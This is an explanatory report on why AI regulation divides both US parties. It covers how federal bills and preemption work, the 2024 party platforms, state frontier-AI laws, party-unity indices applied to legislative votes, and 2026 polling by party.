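# Why AI regulation divides both US parties: safety, jobs, corporate power and the prospects of a federal law

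## The parties' stated positions and how a federal AI law is made

In the United States, Congress can pass artificial intelligence (AI) laws that apply nationwide, the president can direct federal agencies by executive order, and states can pass their own laws. As of early December 2026, Congress has done little. Two presidents have issued executive orders that take opposing approaches, and three states have imposed safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

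AI regulation often does not divide the parties as Americans usually expect, with Democrats favoring rules for business and Republicans resisting them. Members of both parties have proposed AI rules because they fear dangerous systems, lost jobs or the power of a few technology firms, and members of both have opposed such rules. These divisions matter now because neither party will be able to legislate alone from January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House and Senate while Donald Trump, a Republican who opposes most AI rules, remains president.

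### How a bill becomes law

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, but most bills go no further. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the usual path of those that advance.

A bill goes first to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. The chair, always a member of the majority party, chooses which bills get a hearing or a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Broad AI bills face an added difficulty because their parts fall to different committees. In 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, gathered many AI proposals into one package. The business news site PYMNTS (2026) described it as something of a placeholder until the next Congress, partly because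 several House committees would each have to vote on their own sections. A bill that has not become law expires when the two-year Congress ends, so sponsors of any AI bill still pending will have to start again in January 2027.

In the full House, a simple majority is enough to pass a bill, which means 218 votes if all 435 members vote. The majority party's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor, so a Speaker who opposes a bill can usually block it even if most members would support it. For bills with wide backing, leaders can use a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting.

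Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. Opponents can use this to delay a bill indefinitely, which is called a filibuster. To end one, 16 senators sign a cloture motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths of senators (normally 60) vote for it, debate can last at most 30 more hours, and the bill then needs only a simple majority to pass. Supporters may need 60 votes twice, because senators can also filibuster the motion to take up the bill.

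An AI measure can also pass as part of another bill. Before cloture, senators may generally offer amendments unrelated to the bill under debate, and lawmakers often attach other measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill Congress passes every year.

Both chambers must approve identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. After a veto, the bill becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override, which takes 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone votes. Because overrides are rare, Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position before it passes a bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. A president who dislikes a bill can therefore shape it or discourage anyone from bringing it up.

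The House and Senate hold many votes by voice, without recording how each member voted. Only a roll-call vote creates that record, so a senator can talk about AI for years without casting a recorded vote on it.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so a federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) describes two forms. Congress can write an explicit preemption clause into a statute, or courts can infer from the statute's structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace state law.

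A federal floor is a national minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in force. Under the federal minimum wage, for example, employers must pay at least the federal rate, and a state may require more. According to a one-page legal summary from Duke University (2022), legislators create a floor by combining a preemption clause with a savings clause, which protects stricter state requirements.

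A federal ceiling also blocks stricter state laws. The Supreme Court's 2000 decision in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* is an example. Federal safety rules had let carmakers choose among several kinds of passenger restraint, but an injured driver argued that state law had required Honda to fit an airbag. The Court ruled against her because a state duty to install airbags would have removed a choice that federal regulators had deliberately left open. The case complicates drafting a floor because the Court found preemption by implication, even though the statute's own preemption clause did not cover her claim.

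Suppose a state requires AI developers to undergo independent safety audits, and Congress then passes a law requiring only that they publish a safety plan. If the federal law is a floor, the state can keep its audit requirement, but if it is a ceiling, the requirement ends and developers in that state have lighter duties than before. According to *Preemption* (2025), a guide by the public health group ChangeLab Solutions, business groups tend to prefer ceilings for this reason, while advocates of stricter protection tend to oppose them. A ceiling may also spare a company that sells one product nationwide from fifty overlapping or conflicting rules, and federal agencies may have expertise that states lack. Defenders of state power answer that states can experiment and are closer to their voters.

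A bill can also override some state laws and leave others in place. In June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), it would require top frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. It would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI, and would keep their general privacy, civil rights and consumer protection laws.

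### What the parties put in writing

Every four years, each national party adopts a platform, a written statement of its positions. According to Ballotpedia's *The Democratic Party Platform, 2024*, the platform does not bind Democratic officials or candidates. The Republican platform is not binding either. A platform is still the closest thing a party has to an official doctrine. Republicans adopted theirs on July 15, 2024, and Democrats on August 19. The Democratic platform committee had approved its text before President Joe Biden left the race, so the platform is full of plans for a second Biden term even though he was no longer running when it was adopted.

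The Republican Party (2024) dealt with AI in two sentences under the heading "Champion Innovation". The party said it would repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which it accused of imposing left-wing ideas on the technology. In its place, the party supported "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", but did not explain what that would require of companies or agencies.

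Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on returning to office in January 2025, as he had promised, and signed a replacement within days, as Fortune (2025) reported. The new order required officials to review every policy that had come out of Biden's and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas." Some on the free-market right had objected to Biden's method as much as to the order's content. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, argued that the White House should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree. That objection is hard to limit to Biden, and a later president could restore by executive order what Trump rescinded.

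The Democratic National Committee (2024) gave AI about a page. Democrats described a technology with "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", useful for curing diseases and also for fraud, voice cloning and discrimination. They praised Biden's order, which had directed agencies to set standards for safety, privacy, civil rights, workers and competition. They also praised the AI Safety Institute, which his administration had created within the government's standards agency to set standards for testing powerful models before public release. For a second term they promised to fund the institute's work on dangerous capabilities, ban AI voice impersonation, and add protections in health care, finance, education, housing and transportation. They said workers should have a voice in how employers use AI and a fair share of the gains.

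The two parties' AI passages differed in length, but neither said what should happen to state AI laws. Democrats also did not promise a law requiring developers to submit to the institute's tests. Their program relied largely on agency guidance, which helps explain why a new president could undo so much of it.

Elsewhere in their platform, Republicans promised to "slash Regulations that stifle Jobs, Freedom, Innovation" and to bring back Trump's first-term deregulation. Democrats ran on stronger enforcement of rules on wages, drug prices, banks and hidden fees.

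On labor, Republicans said their party must again be the party of industry and workers, but the threats they named came from abroad: imports, outsourcing and immigration. They proposed nothing on unions or automation. Democrats backed the PRO Act, a bill to strengthen workers' right to organize, and opposed state right-to-work laws, which bar contracts that make union fees a condition of employment.

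The parties' platforms differ most on antitrust. Democrats boasted of tougher merger enforcement and called for laws to stop large technology platforms from favoring their own products. The Republican platform has no antitrust plank. The Washington Post noted at the time that Republicans had left out antitrust enforcement against technology giants, although it had increased during Trump's first term (quoted in Tech Oversight Project, *Project 2025 and RNC platform*, 2024).

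The parties divide less neatly over state power, and each defends the states when it likes what they do. Republicans would close the federal Department of Education and leave schooling to the states, and they celebrated the return of abortion law to the states. Yet they would cut federal money to cities and states that decline to help with immigration enforcement. Democrats wanted a higher federal minimum wage, which states could exceed, and a national labor policy that would leave less room for state right-to-work laws.

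### Where the doctrines would lead on AI

If members of Congress simply applied these texts to AI, Republicans would take a light-touch approach, relying on existing law and industry self-regulation and adding few new duties. They would respond to job losses with tariffs and growth, and would not try to limit the size of AI companies. Democrats would want government testing of powerful models, extra rules for sensitive sectors, a say for workers, and antitrust enforcement against dominant firms. Democrats would vote for AI bills and Republicans against them, as they do on many other kinds of business regulation.

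The Republican platform supports both less regulation and returning power to the states, and these goals conflict over whether federal law should preempt, or override, state AI laws. A Republican who wants less regulation should favor preemption, while one who wants power returned to the states should oppose it. Democrats have a milder version of this problem, because a strong national standard might justify losing a few state laws.

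Republicans also pledged to raise the security standards for critical systems and networks and defend them against "malicious cyber actors". If frontier models can break into such systems, that pledge favors some federal rules for AI, even though the party promised to cut regulation.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The February 2026 edition of the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours after notice to remove them. By the August edition, the Senate had passed a bill letting victims of sexual deepfakes sue, but it had not become law, and a bill against deceptive AI-made election material had only been introduced. General laws on fraud, discrimination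 and consumer protection still apply to uses of AI.

The rules aimed at frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the trade news outlet The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier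 AI*, July 2026). The Obernolte-Trahan draft would suspend the state frontier laws for three years.

Some leaders do take the positions expected of their parties. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson saying of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Trump called the alarm over AI a hoax. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, rejected a light-touch approach and any preemption that came with a weak federal standard.

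Other members broke with their parties' positions that month. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was promoting a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, to have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was drafting an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Some of Trahan's fellow Democrats disliked the override of state laws she had backed, but the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited her work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI. Roll Call found that neither party had settled on a plan. Why do so many members depart from their parties' doctrines on AI, and can those departures produce a lasting law?

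## How to tell whether an issue cuts across parties

A few members of each party break ranks on almost every issue, so finding some Republicans who want AI rules and some Democrats who resist them is weak evidence that the issue cuts across parties. An issue is cross-cutting when it divides the members within each party more than it divides the parties from each other. Political scientists have theories of how such issues arise and why many do not last, and they can check with simple arithmetic whether a particular vote fits the definition.

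### Which conflicts parties take up

E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that a country has far more disagreements than its politics can handle at once, and that parties form around a few of them. Each party stays united only as long as its members care more about those disagreements than about the ones they have with each other. A new conflict that cuts across the old one threatens party leaders because it turns some of their allies into opponents, so they have reason to keep it off the agenda. Schattschneider wrote, "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." People who are losing the old conflict have the opposite incentive, and try to draw a wider public into the new one.

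For AI, this predicts that leaders in both parties will avoid floor votes or present AI as an issue on which their own members already agree. The 2024 Republican platform fits, since it treated Biden's AI order mainly as a way to promote left-wing ideas. The scarcity of floor votes on broad AI bills also fits, but it is weak evidence because overlapping committees and a crowded calendar would keep such bills off the floor even if no leader objected to them.

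Supporters of a bill can also gain by keeping an old conflict out of it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) traces Idaho's 2019 law on the software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. Opponents in a House committee disputed the claim of bias, and the committee narrowly approved the bill. Its Republican sponsor then dropped that requirement and asked only that the public be able to inspect how the software worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed that version unanimously.

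### The line that predicts most votes

From the 1980s on, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the NOMINATE model to find how few dimensions can account for votes in Congress. It gives each member a position x on a line and each vote two outcomes on the same line, y if the yeas win and n if the nays do. Apart from some random error, a member votes yea when x is closer to y than to n. Most yeas therefore fall on one side of the midpoint between y and n, called the cutting point, and most nays fall on the other. A computer searches for the positions and cutting points that make the recorded votes most probable.

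The method uses no information about members' parties or the subjects of the bills, but one line running from liberal to conservative correctly sorts more than four-fifths of all votes cast since 1789, and more than nine-tenths in recent Congresses. A second line mattered in the mid-20th century, when civil rights divided northern Democrats from southern ones. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) applied a later version of the method to 1,221 floor votes from Congresses since 2007. Democrats mostly fell on the left of the main axis and Republicans on the right.

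A high success rate can flatter the model. If 96 of 100 senators vote yea, guessing "yea" for everyone is right 96 percent of the time. Poole and Rosenthal therefore also reported how far the model improves on that guess:

Proportional reduction in error = (votes on the losing side − model's errors) ÷ votes on the losing side

Their work suggests that recorded votes on AI will split along the usual left-right line, whatever members say in hearings. If AI cut across parties in Congress, the model would make unusually many errors on AI votes, for instance because the most liberal Democrats and the most populist Republicans voted together against the middle. Congress has held too few contested AI votes to test this. The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against blocking state AI laws can't be used, because the method excludes votes with a minority below 2.5 percent.

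### How a split issue can sort the parties

In the 1950s, a voter who cared about civil rights had no obvious party, because each had a liberal and a conservative wing on race. In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson described how that changed. The 1958 elections brought more northern liberal Democrats into Congress. In 1964 the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act. Voters noticed that the parties now differed and sorted themselves accordingly over the following years. In this account, leaders move first and the public follows slowly, partly as younger voters replace older ones.

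If AI follows this path, the present mixture of views inside each party will end when the two parties' national leaders take plainly different positions. The theory does not predict which party would take which side, or that sorting must happen. Carmines and Stimson thought that most new issues either fade or become part of an existing dispute between the parties.

The political scientist Eric Schickler later disputed the order of events. As *A Dynamic Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for the Partisan Realignment* (2025) explains, he pointed out that senior southern Democrats controlled the House Rules Committee and blocked most civil rights bills, so few ever reached a vote. He looked instead at speeches, bill sponsorships and the petitions members sign to force a bill out of committee. On that evidence he dated the change to the 1940s and thought it began with ordinary members and their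 constituents before national leaders took it up. If he is right, party sorting on AI could be well under way before any roll-call vote showed it.

Jacobson and colleagues found a small change of this kind in Illinois. In 2019 legislators of both parties voted to require employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later an amendment required some of those employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the amendment as a minimal burden, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

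### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle offered a different explanation for odd alliances in a 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*. Laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays had the support of Baptists, who objected to drinking, and of bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor and gained a day without competition. The two groups never had to meet. Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason to vote for the law, and bootleggers had the money and motive to keep it in place. Yandle argued that regulation is more likely to pass and last when both kinds of supporter back it.

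Idaho's law on risk scores in bail decisions closely fits this pattern. The head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, helped draft the bill and testified for it. These companies lose customers when courts release more defendants based on risk scores. The American Civil Liberties Union raised an earlier case in which the state had used an algorithm to make Medicaid decisions. But the state's criminal defense lawyers, who wanted bail reform, opposed the bill. Jacobson and colleagues concluded that Republican attentiveness to business "can cut both ways", since an industry that AI threatens may ask for rules.

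The Illinois frontier law, SB 315, is a harder case. OpenAI and Anthropic backed it, according to a report carried by The X Radio. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reported that its amendments came out of requests from Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans. One amendment made clear that the law creates no civil liability, which any developer would welcome. But SB 315 puts its duties on large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, while a true bootlegger wants a law that burdens someone else. The companies may have judged that a modest rule now would prevent a stricter one, or they may have thought the rule was right.

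Yandle's theory predicts that AI laws will pass by wide margins as long as the firms with a stake in them find them acceptable. It gives no reason to expect the same majority for a stricter law.

### Two measures of party division

Since the 1920s political scientists have used an index devised by Stuart Rice to measure how united a party is on a vote:

Rice index = |% of the party voting yea − % of the party voting nay|

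It runs from 0, when a party splits evenly, to 100, when everyone votes the same way. A companion measure compares the parties with each other:

Index of likeness = 100 − |% of Democrats voting yea − % of Republicans voting yea|

The index of likeness is 100 when the same share of each party votes yea and 0 when every Democrat opposes every Republican. A cross-cutting vote has a high index of likeness and a low Rice index in both parties, meaning that each party is split. The second condition is necessary because likeness also reaches 100 when everyone votes the same way. Both indices count only members who vote.

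The House vote on the Civil Rights Act in February 1964 is an example of a cross-cutting vote. Democrats voted for it 152–96, or 61 percent yea, and Republicans 138–34, or 80 percent. The Democratic Rice index was 23, the Republican index was 60, and likeness was 81. Knowing a member's party did not help predict the vote, because most members of each party voted yea. Guessing by party produces the same 130 errors as guessing "yea" for everyone, so the proportional reduction in error is zero.

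### The votes on three state laws

The vote on California's SB 53 followed a different pattern. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) lists the members on each side of the 59–7 vote of September 12, 2025. Matching those names to parties gives 55–0 among Democrats and 4–7 among Republicans. The Rice index is 100 for Democrats and 27 for Republicans, who voted 36 percent yea and 64 percent nay. The likeness between the parties is 100 − (100 − 36), or 36.

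| Vote | Democrats | Republicans | Rice index, Democrats | Rice index, Republicans | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. House, Civil Rights Act, February 1964 | 152–96 | 138–34 | 23 | 60 | 81 |
| California Senate, early SB 53, May 2025 | all yea | all yea | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| California Assembly, final SB 53, September 2025 | 55–0 | 4–7 | 100 | 27 | 36 |
| Illinois House, SB 315, May 2026 | all yea | all yea | 100 | 100 | 100 |

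By the definition, SB 53 did not cut across the parties in the Assembly, because it divided only one of them. Guessing each member's vote from their party gets four votes wrong, and guessing "yea" for everyone gets seven wrong, so using party removes 43 percent of the error.

Nine of the Assembly's 20 Republicans did not vote on SB 53. All 20 had voted on the bill just before it, which suggests that the nine were in the chamber and chose not to vote. A California bill needs a majority of all members to pass, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Counting every non-voter as a no lowers Republican support to 20 percent and likeness to 28.

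The four Republicans who voted for SB 53 were not simply the party's moderates. The next day all four opposed AB 1084, a bill making it easier to change one's name and gender on official records. The only Republican who voted for that bill, Greg Wallis, had voted against SB 53. If the left-right line explained both votes, the Republicans nearest the Democrats should have voted with them on both. Five members' votes on two bills are too little evidence to settle the matter, but Poole and Rosenthal's method would count this kind of mismatch as error.

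Support for SB 53 shrank as amendments added requirements for developers. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May 2025. At that stage it protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, and its first committee had received no letters of opposition, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Later amendments required developers to publish a safety framework and added fines for breaking the rules. Even the final text was "much narrower" than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Senate approved the final text of SB 53 by 29–8.

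That second Senate vote may well have followed party lines. A roll call on Plural Policy, a legislative data site, shows that the Senate had 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans. If 29 Democrats voted one way and eight Republicans the other, with three senators not voting, that would give this total and a likeness of zero. But the total doesn't prove this, since some of the eight could have been Democrats.

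In Illinois the House passed SB 315 by 110–0 and the Senate by 52–5. The Senate total is more informative than California's because there were so few noes. Democrats hold 40 of the 59 Senate seats. Even if all five noes came from Republicans, more than 70 percent of the Republicans who voted said yes, and likeness was at least 71. The vote was close to consensus and did not cut across the parties, since no more than about one Democrat in eight can have dissented.

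New York's RAISE Act provides less evidence. City & State (2025) reported that both chambers approved it despite intense late lobbying by technology companies, but did not give the vote count by party, which both indexes require.

Democrats controlled both chambers in all three states and could have passed these bills without Republican votes. Republicans' votes therefore show how they wanted to appear on AI safety, which may differ from how they would vote if the outcome depended on them.

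### Studies of AI bills and the legislators who vote on them

Accounts of state politics disagree about whether AI is becoming more partisan. Michigan Public reported in February 2026 that Democrats and Republicans in the states were coming together on AI and data centers, and quoted the political scientist David Primo as saying that big technology companies had "scrambled the typical ideological alignments of the left and the right". Tech Policy Press' *The politics of AI innovation in the US states* accepted that concern about AI crosses party lines but found the issue becoming more partisan, with Republicans tending to favor minimal rules and Democrats more active regulation.

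Counting bills by their sponsors' party understates agreement between the parties. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counted 173 state AI bills introduced by Democrats in 2025, 84 by Republicans and only three by both. But a bill sponsored by one party can win votes from the other, as SB 53 did when Republicans voted for it although both its sponsors were Democrats. According to PYMNTS' summary of the Brookings data, bills against sexual deepfakes and child abuse material often had support from both parties, while other subjects divided them.

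The parties' bills also differ in what they try to control, though not consistently. PYMNTS reported that Democratic bills in the states tended to cover AI governance broadly and Republican bills to target specific uses such as election fraud. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* described nearly the reverse in Congress, where Republican bills aimed more at the underlying technology and Democratic ones at individual misuse, though this is a journalist's characterization and not a systematic count. Still, the two accounts make it hard to identify a settled party position on what AI law should regulate.

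Roll-call votes are a more direct test. Chinnu Parinandi and colleagues identified 181 state AI bills up to 2022 and collected the votes on them, as Parinandi explained in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*. According to Jacobson and colleagues' summary of the results, individual legislators' party and ideology played a growing role, with a partisan divide on consumer protection. Unemployment and inflation did more to explain which states adopted AI laws than one-party control of the state government, which did not explain it. Parinandi called the study dated, since it ends before the recent surge of AI bills.

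In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed 7,355 state legislators and received 129 responses from 44 states, a rate of about 2 percent, with Republicans somewhat overrepresented. The two parties gave similar answers on whether AI is a problem, with 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans calling its social and ethical risks a major concern. Sixty-five percent of all respondents wanted to start regulating at once, with no significant party difference. If the answers on risk had been votes, the index of likeness would have been 94.

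The parties differed more on questions about government power than on job automation. Formal regulation had the support of 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans, which gives a likeness score of 71 (100 minus the gap between the parties). The score for police use of AI was 67, because 51 percent of Democrats but only 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The score for job automation was 88. These figures are imprecise because so few legislators replied, and the survey predates ChatGPT. The ranking of issues is still informative because it matches what the same researchers found in four enacted bills, where votes ranged from unanimous in Idaho to party-line in Colorado, on a 2021 bill about bias in insurers' use of algorithms.

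Some of the agreement between the parties has been called a "pseudo-consensus", because legislators can vote unanimously while agreeing on very little. A Republican may vote for a disclosure rule because it costs businesses little and implicitly approves the use of AI. A Democrat may vote for the same rule because nothing stronger can pass yet, and expect to push for more later.

### What votes and sponsorships miss

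Most AI bills never get a floor vote. State legislatures considered more than 1,000 in 2025 and enacted about 100, according to *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026). New York's Senate passed a broader AI bill, covering discrimination and transparency, in the same session as the RAISE Act. It died in the Assembly, so there is no record of how most Assembly members would have voted. Leaders tend to bring up bills they expect to pass, often after sponsors have removed the provisions that divided members. The votes that do take place therefore overstate agreement on AI as a whole. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their case studies, which include only bills that became law.

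Near-unanimous votes make it hard to measure disagreement in other countries too. *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (2026) reports that the average bill to reach the floor of South Korea's National Assembly from 2004 to 2008 won 96.1 percent of the vote. The study excluded bills with missing records or too little disagreement, which left 494 of 1,936. A similar study would discard Illinois's 110–0 vote on SB 315. That vote shows that no House member wanted to vote against the bill, but not whether they feared dangerous models, trusted the companies that supported it, or saw no reason to oppose a popular bill.

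Sponsorship avoids some of these problems, because members can put their names to a bill that leaders will never schedule. But sponsoring a bill takes almost no effort. *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (2026) recounts that in March 2023, during negotiations over the federal debt limit, Representative Andy Biggs and five colleagues from the conservative Freedom Caucus introduced more than 500 spending-cut bills in a single day. The timing of a signature can help show whether a member is committed to a bill or signing as a courtesy. *Disentangling Active and Passive Cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (2022) distinguishes members who join a bill at its introduction from those who sign later, and traces the signatures to two motives, backing a colleague and backing the content of the bill. A Republican could cosponsor a Democrat's AI bill for either reason.

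## What Republican and Democratic voters say about AI

Legislators rarely cast recorded votes on AI, but pollsters ask the public about it every few weeks. In 2026 polls, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats wanted more regulation. Few voters ranked AI among their main concerns, however, and the parties agreed less when a question named something the country might lose by slowing AI down.

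### What majorities in both parties support

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on interviews with 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, 2026. Ninety-one percent said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none.

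Majorities that large leave limited room for the parties to disagree. Even if Republicans made up 30 percent of the sample and every adult who did not support the safety standards was a Republican, 53 percent of Republicans would still have supported them.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,330 adults in February and March whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-five percent said too little, including 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans. Another 39 percent of Republicans said about the right amount, and 7 percent said too much.

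In a CNN poll released on September 24, 85 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 63 percent of Republicans said the federal government had not done enough to regulate AI's development, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, conducted over the six days ending October 5, found that 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter regulation, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a smaller difference between the parties. In the university's July survey of 5,154 adults, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

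Polls differ on how far apart the parties are on the speed of AI development. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research group NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). YouGov (2026) had found a much smaller gap around the start of June, when 71 percent of Democrats, 59 percent of independents and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly.

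The comparison below also includes two other polls. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is by Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned polling project. *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online poll of 1,007 likely voters. Its published results list no sponsor. Its question was "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", with safety and innovation as the choices. The last column applies the index of likeness to the answers as if they were votes.

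| Answer | Poll | Democrats (%) | Independents (%) | Republicans (%) | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb.–March | 77 | 72 | 53 | 76 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 71 | 59 | 66 | 95 |
| AI should be strictly regulated | Rutgers, July 5–Aug. 1 | 62 | — | 57 | 95 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI*, Sept. 15–16 | 80 | 77 | 73 | 93 |
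| Government has not done enough to regulate AI | CNN, in The Yeshiva World, September | 85 | 67 | 63 | 78 |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, in Labow, Sept. 24–28 | 76 | — | 54 | 78 |
| Supports stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒, to Oct. 5 | 80 | — | 61 | 81 |
| Wants more regulation | Navigator Research, October | 74 | 56 | 61 | 87 |
| Supports limits on building data centers | Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒, to Oct. 5 | 69 | 55 | 43 | 74 |

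Voters in both parties worry about AI's effect on jobs. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of registered voters called AI a threat to American workers, more than the 74 percent who feared competition from foreign workers or the 60 percent who feared illegal immigration. The Republican platform had emphasized both of those threats. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said protecting workers should be important in the government's approach to AI, with similar shares in each party.

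Distrust of the industry also crosses party lines. In a poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress (2025), voters could say that large technology companies have too much or too little influence over AI policy. Only 9 percent of Democrats and 7 percent of Republicans said too little. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reported the same bipartisan distrust from a University of Southern California survey.

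Republicans used to have less trust than Democrats in the government to regulate AI, but by February 2026 Democrats had less, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The most likely reason is control of the White House, since people tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it. In an earlier Pew survey, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44 percent of adults trusted the country to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent had little or no trust. A January 2026 Fox News poll found that 63 percent of all registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same share as in 2023.

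### Divisions inside the parties

An issue is cross-cutting only if each party is divided over it, so high likeness scores between the parties are not enough. In an AP-NORC poll, 54 percent of Republicans said AI was moving too fast and 46 percent did not, which gives a Rice index (the gap between the two shares) of 8. The Democratic index is 52, so Republican voters are split almost evenly while Democratic voters lean heavily one way. Legislators divided in much the same way when the California Assembly voted on SB 53.

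Some of the Republican split over AI follows attitudes to Trump. In Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (May 2026), 51 percent of Trump voters who do not identify with his MAGA movement thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 42 percent of those who do.

Other differences have little to do with party. In the Annenberg survey, 83 percent of those with a very negative view of AI's impact said the government had done too little, compared with 43 percent of those with a very positive view. That 40-point gap is much wider than the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans, although only 84 people were in the very positive group. Navigator Research found that 45 percent of women were anxious about AI and 21 percent were hopeful, while men were evenly divided. The party gap in anxiety was 12 points. The polls are less consistent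 on age. Adults under 30 were more concerned than those over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, but a Fox News poll in January had found that voters over 65 were more likely than young voters to say AI was moving too fast.

The poll for Demand Progress gives the best evidence that voters treat AI differently from other industries, because it asked the same people similar questions about regulating AI and regulating business in general. On AI, 71 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans said their greater worry was that the government would do too little. On business in general, 65 percent of Democrats worried more about too little regulation, while 61 percent of Republicans worried more about too much and only 25 percent about too little. The gap between the parties on "too little" was therefore 9 points for AI and 40 for business in general. Demand Progress commissioned the poll to use in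 the dispute over state AI laws, so it had an interest in showing that voters want AI regulated, but not obviously in showing that they treat AI differently from other industries.

### The party gap before and after September 2026

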